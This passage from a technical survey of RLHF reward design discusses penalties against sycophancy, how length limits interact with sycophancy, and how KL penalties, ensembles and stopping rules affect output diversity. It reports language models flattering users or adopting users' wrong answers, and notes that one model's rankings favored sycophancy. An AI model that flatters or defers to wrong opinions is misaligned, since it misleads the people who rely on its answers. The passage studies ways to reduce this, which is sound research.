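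To detect sycophancy, the grader compares the response with new responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion. If the substance differs, the opinion probably caused the difference. The method needs extra responses for every prompt, and it may penalize the model for taking useful advice, because a correct opinion can also change an answer.

The researchers estimated the initial weights from rankings by three language models following the constitution. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma's rankings thus favored sycophancy, even though the constitution discourages it. This bias appeared as a single weight that the researchers could change, whereas it would have been hard to see in an ordinary reward model.

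They then selected the highest-scoring response to each training prompt under penalties of different strengths and fine-tuned the models on the selected responses. They asked each fine-tuned model to rate a text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank for written arguments. The difference did not disappear, partly because the grader's sycophancy scores were noisy.

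This test measures flattery, which Shapira and colleagues' definition of sycophancy leaves out. It also involves limited optimization pressure, because the models learned from a fixed set of candidate responses and could not try new ones that might exploit weaknesses in the grader.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The reward had separate terms for resisting pressure, following the evidence in the prompt, taking a clear position and being correct, and it subtracted a penalty for hedging or agreeing with the asserted opinion. Sycophancy fell in all five models. Most of the measures closely resemble the reward terms, so the results on SycophancyEval, a benchmark with forms of pressure absent from training, are more convincing. On that benchmark, the models' tendency to adopt a suggested wrong answer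 fell by up to 17 points.

### Length and sycophancy

Without a safeguard against short answers, Mohsin and colleagues' method also caused the policy to drift toward brief, noncommittal replies, and the average length fell below 60 tokens by step 400. When all the responses to a prompt are equally vague, they earn nearly the same reward, which leaves GRPO with almost no training signal. The researchers prevented the drift with supervised training on evidence-based answers beforehand and a strong KL penalty (β = 0.2).

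In this case, an attempt to reduce sycophancy made answers shorter. A limit on length can also change sycophancy if endorsements and corrections tend to differ in length. Lamparth and colleagues found that length and sycophancy were linked in the responses of eight language models, and treat such links as a precondition for bias substitution.

Corrections may often be longer than agreement because they have to explain what is wrong. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise. The response that agrees has 33 words, and the one that corrects the mistake has 44. But flattery could easily be longer than honest feedback, since praising a weak poem in detail takes more words than briefly saying it is weak.

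A length limit can reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on whether endorsements of false beliefs are longer or shorter than corrections. Suppose the reference policy endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and training subtracts 0.01 reward points per token with a KL coefficient of β = 0.5. If endorsements are 30 tokens shorter than corrections, the penalty gives them a 0.3-point advantage, which multiplies their odds by exp(0.6), or about 1.8, and raises their share to 31%. If endorsements are 30 tokens longer, the same penalty lowers their share to 12%.

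A developer can estimate this effect before training by comparing how long the current policy's endorsements and corrections are, separately for factual claims and for requests for feedback. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend testing any correction for a reward bias with best-of-n or actual training, using at least two reference policies, and reporting the changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together.

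## Diversity loss: what a KL limit, an ensemble or an earlier checkpoint preserves

Few studies of constraints, ensembles or stopping rules have measured how diverse the trained policy's outputs are, so we have to infer some of these methods' likely effects from theory.

### Variety within a prompt, across prompts and across models

A model may write nearly the same poem every time someone asks for one about the sea, yet write quite different poems about other subjects. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measure these two kinds of variety separately. Let D be any score for how varied a set of responses is, and let Oᵢ be the responses sampled for prompt i out of N prompts. Then

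per-input diversity = (1/N) · Σᵢ D(Oᵢ)

across-input diversity = D(one response from each Oᵢ)

The diversity measure D has three versions. The first counts distinct word sequences and corrects for length. The second is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The third uses a classifier to check how often responses contradict each other and how often one implies another.

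Different models can also resemble each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measure this by comparing responses yₐ and y_b from models a and b to the same prompt:

similarity(a, b) = average of cos(e(yₐ), e(y_b))

Here e(y) is the embedding of y. Two models that each repeat a single answer have no per-input diversity, but they can still have low similarity to each other.

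When responses fall into distinct kinds, the effective number of kinds is exp(H), where H is the entropy of each kind's share of the responses. This number is 3 for three equally common kinds and approaches 1 as one kind's share approaches 100%.

### Why a correct reward still narrows the answers

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this collapse as a separate problem from reward error. If one response has the highest reward, a policy that maximizes reward alone produces only that response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

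Suppose the reference policy has three good responses to a prompt, and the reward scores them correctly at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The formula for the optimal policy gives these results:

| Policy | A (reward 1.0) | B (reward 0.9) | C (reward 0.8) | Effective number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.9 | 0.92 |
| β = 1 | 43% | 39% | 18% | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| β = 0.05 | 87% | 12% | 1% | 1.5 | 0.99 |

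By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer A to B only 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.05, the policy writes A about seven times as often as B, and the average reward is only 0.07 higher than before training.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that RLHF overrepresents majority preferences. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and a share p of people prefer the first, the trained policy's odds of giving the first over the second are (p/(1 − p)) to the power 1/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. Any β below 1 exaggerates the majority preference. Their example is a choice between two synonyms, where people have almost no preference but the trained policy uses one word nearly all the time.

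A KL penalty prevents complete collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy could produce. But that probability can be small. At β = 0.05, response C keeps a probability of 0.8%, so 16 samples would include it about 12% of the time, compared with 97% for the reference policy.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when all good answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy itself tends to concentrate on those the reference policy favours if the KL penalty is weak. Suppose the reference policy solves a maths problem by a common method 2% of the time and by a rare method 0.02% of the time. Both solutions earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 100 to 1. Once training has removed the failures,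 99% of the answers use the common method.

The covariance identity shows how fast the narrowing happens. Entropy changes at the rate −Cov(log π, r). Substituting the optimal policy at pressure t = 1/β gives

dH/dt = −Cov(log π_ref, r) − t · Var(r)

The covariance term can raise or lower entropy, but the variance term can only lower it, whether or not the reward is accurate. Average reward rises at the rate Var(r), so if the covariance term is zero, entropy falls by t nats per unit of reward gained. At t = 20, raising average reward by 0.01 points lowers entropy by about 0.2 nats, which reduces the effective number of responses by about 18%.

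### What the KL penalty preserved in practice

Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and compared them with summaries from the supervised model that PPO started from. Per-input diversity was much lower after RLHF by both the word-sequence and the embedding measure, but not meaningfully different by the contradiction measure. Across-input diversity fell only slightly. Best-of-16 sampling kept across-input diversity about as high as in the supervised model, so the reward model alone does not explain the slight drop after RLHF.

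In the same experiment with OPT, an older model family, the largest of the five models (6.7 billion parameters) had a per-input embedding diversity of 0.45 after supervised training and 0.06 after RLHF. Its across-input diversity was 0.73 in both cases. After RLHF, the model still wrote different summaries for different posts, but its summaries of any one post barely varied.

Kirk and colleagues then varied β from 0.01 to 1 and found that a stronger penalty reduced per-input diversity further and generally produced worse summaries. The formula for the optimal policy implies that diversity should rise instead, since that policy approaches the more diverse supervised model as β grows. The strongly penalized runs therefore probably ended far from their optimum, though the paper doesn't establish why. The sweep covered one model and one task, but it is direct evidence that raising β does not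 reliably protect diversity.

In early tests on instruction following, they found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected that the diversity measures were at fault, since these suit short outputs, and noted that RLHF's longer answers can distort the comparison.

### Losses before the reference policy

A KL limit cannot restore variety that the reference policy lost in earlier training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. The Think version learned to reason from examples written by two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero version skipped supervised training and direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base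 model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning caused the smallest losses, even though it had no KL penalty. But it used rewards that a program could verify, so the result may not carry over to learned preferences. Most of Think's loss came from supervised training. A KL limit measured from the supervised checkpoint would have held the policy near a model that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity.

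Whether diversity appears to rise or fall can depend on how it is measured. On a creative-writing task, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was telling more similar stories in more varied wording. A language-model judge still chose those stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a developer who tracked only quality and vocabulary would have missed the fall in embedding diversity.

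Some loss of variety is desirable because it comes from removing wrong answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) isolates the rest by counting only correct solutions:

effective number of correct strategies = exp(H(Z | the solution is correct))

Z is the strategy a solution uses. Moving probability from wrong solutions to right ones leaves this number unchanged as long as the mix of strategies among the right ones stays the same. Karouzos and colleagues used embeddings to make a similar separation. When they compared only correct responses, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of precise instruction following, but only 38% remained on a set of basic programming problems.

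### How similar are different models?

Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models and sampled 50 responses per prompt from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For comparison, responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that that comparison is too easy, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. When they paired answers that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.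 Neither paper provides a matched human baseline to show how much of that convergence is unusual.

Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models one of the prompts, which asked for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Among answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably increased diversity.

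Both papers tested released models, so they cannot show how much of the similarity came from preference training. Collapse is also not universal, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied on some datasets than the target they are meant to match. In those cases, more entropy would not be an improvement.

### A run followed epoch by epoch

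Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through 20 passes, or epochs, over a set of maths problems. The reward was an exact check of the answer. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

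With a large k, pass@k mainly reflects how many problems the model can solve at all. On two harder test sets, the averages were as follows:

| | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Stopping at epoch 5 would have given up 0.4 points of pass@1 but avoided a 4.6-point drop in pass@256. Chen and colleagues did not test a stopping rule, so epoch 5 is a choice made in hindsight. A rule based on a fall in pass@1 might never have stopped the run, because pass@1 stayed nearly flat. Monitoring pass@256 would have shown the decline, but it takes hundreds of attempts per problem.

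The late epochs barely improved pass@1 because training weight shifted toward problems the model could already solve. The share on problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%. If the model has a 1/8 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, pass@256 is already almost 1, so further updates on that problem can barely raise it, though they can still concentrate the policy. When Chen and colleagues updated only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

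The loss of diversity also spreads from one problem to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers even on questions the model had not yet solved, where variety is most useful.

None of the tests of stopping rules described above measured diversity, and pass@k on maths problems is a poor guide to variety in essays or advice. For a preference reward, the entropy formula predicts that an earlier checkpoint will usually be more varied once pressure is high, because the entropy lost per unit of reward gained grows with t. Early in a run, entropy may rise if the reward favours responses that are rare under the reference policy, so the most varied checkpoint could come partway through training.

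### Putting entropy under a constraint

The dialogue experiment of Moskovitz and colleagues included diversity in its evaluation score but did not constrain it separately. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, make it the main objective:

maximize H(π) subject to E[r] ≥ R

The solution, called QEMPO, is π(y | x) = exp(λr(x, y))/Z(x), where λ is the multiplier on the reward constraint. This formula no longer includes the reference policy, so an answer doesn't gain probability just because the original model favoured it.

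The floor R determines how much variety this method can recover. In the three-response example, setting the floor at 0.99, the average reward of the β = 0.05 policy, gives an effective number of about 1.5, barely higher than before. Lowering the floor to 0.95 raises the effective number to 2.5. The method recovers more variety when the reference policy spreads probability very unevenly across equally good answers.

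Pan and colleagues trained four models on preference comparisons. The baseline they call RLHF appears to be DPO in these runs. They also tested soft preference learning, a method from Slocum and colleagues. A KL penalty is the sum of an entropy bonus and a term favouring responses that are likely under the reference policy, and soft preference learning weights the two separately. Each cell below shows average diversity, then quality on the MT-Bench benchmark, which GPT-4o scored out of 10.

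| Starting model | Before training | Baseline | QEMPO | Soft preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 41.3, 6.00 | 40.4, 6.30 | 42.9, 6.54 | 42.7, 6.29 |
| Llama 1B | 41.3, 5.32 | 41.8, 5.68 | 43.8, 5.82 | 43.6, 5.15 |
| Qwen 7B | 37.3, 7.78 | 37.0, 7.90 | 38.7, 7.92 | 40.8, 7.82 |
| Llama 8B | 39.5, 7.67 | 38.0, 7.80 | 39.2, 7.84 | 37.2, 6.71 |

QEMPO produced more varied answers than the baseline in all four models, with no measurable loss of quality. Its quality advantage on the two larger models is within the variation between runs. A version that kept a KL constraint was more diverse on Llama 8B, at 39.7, but its quality fell to 7.31. Soft preference learning had the highest diversity on Qwen 7B but did badly on Llama 8B. The developers of a competing method ran this test.

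Pan and colleagues' derivation includes a constraint that holds the reward at a floor, but their training did not enforce it because they fixed 1/λ at 0.004. An adaptive multiplier could enforce the floor, with the risk of oscillation described earlier.

Rewarding entropy can also backfire. When the researchers added an entropy term to reinforcement learning on maths problems, entropy rose too far and the reward dropped sharply, because the policy could improve its objective by making wrong answers more varied. They fixed this by applying the term only to correct answers. Pass@1 was then about the same as with ordinary training, and pass@k was better at large k. Essays and advice can't be checked for correctness in the same way, so a developer would have to rely on the reward model to decide which answers should be more varied.

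*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different objective that makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. In the three-response example, this gives shares of 37%, 33% and 30%, but lowers the average reward to 0.91, slightly below the reference policy's. The method also needs a reward with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Adding 10 points to every score would make the three shares almost equal.

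### What an ensemble would be likely to do

The ensemble experiments described earlier did not measure the trained policy's diversity, and no published test seems to fill that gap. The entropy formula still applies, with the combined score s in place of r:

dH/dt = −Cov(log π_ref, s) − t · Var(s)

Averaging reward models reduces the variance of the score by shrinking their independent errors. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 across the policy's responses, and each of five reward models adds an independent error with a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 with a single model and 1.2 with the average of five, so the variance term is 40% smaller at the same pressure. Adding more models does not reduce the variance in true quality, which continues to narrow the policy.

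Penalizing disagreement among reward models may reduce diversity. If the models disagree most about unusual responses, the penalty lowers the scores of responses the reference policy rarely writes. That raises Cov(log π_ref, s) and speeds up the loss of entropy. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that such a penalty eliminated overoptimization on a summarization task, but suggests that the penalty may also have kept the policy from exploring unfamiliar responses, including good ones. The paper bases this suggestion on a change in reward scores and did not measure variety.

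The larger risk is that developers may use an ensemble's protection to justify a weaker KL penalty. Coste and colleagues' conservative ensembles needed a KL coefficient of only 0.01, compared with 0.2 for a single reward model. In the three-response example, where the reward has no errors, the optimal policy writes A about 56% of the time at β = 0.2 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.01.
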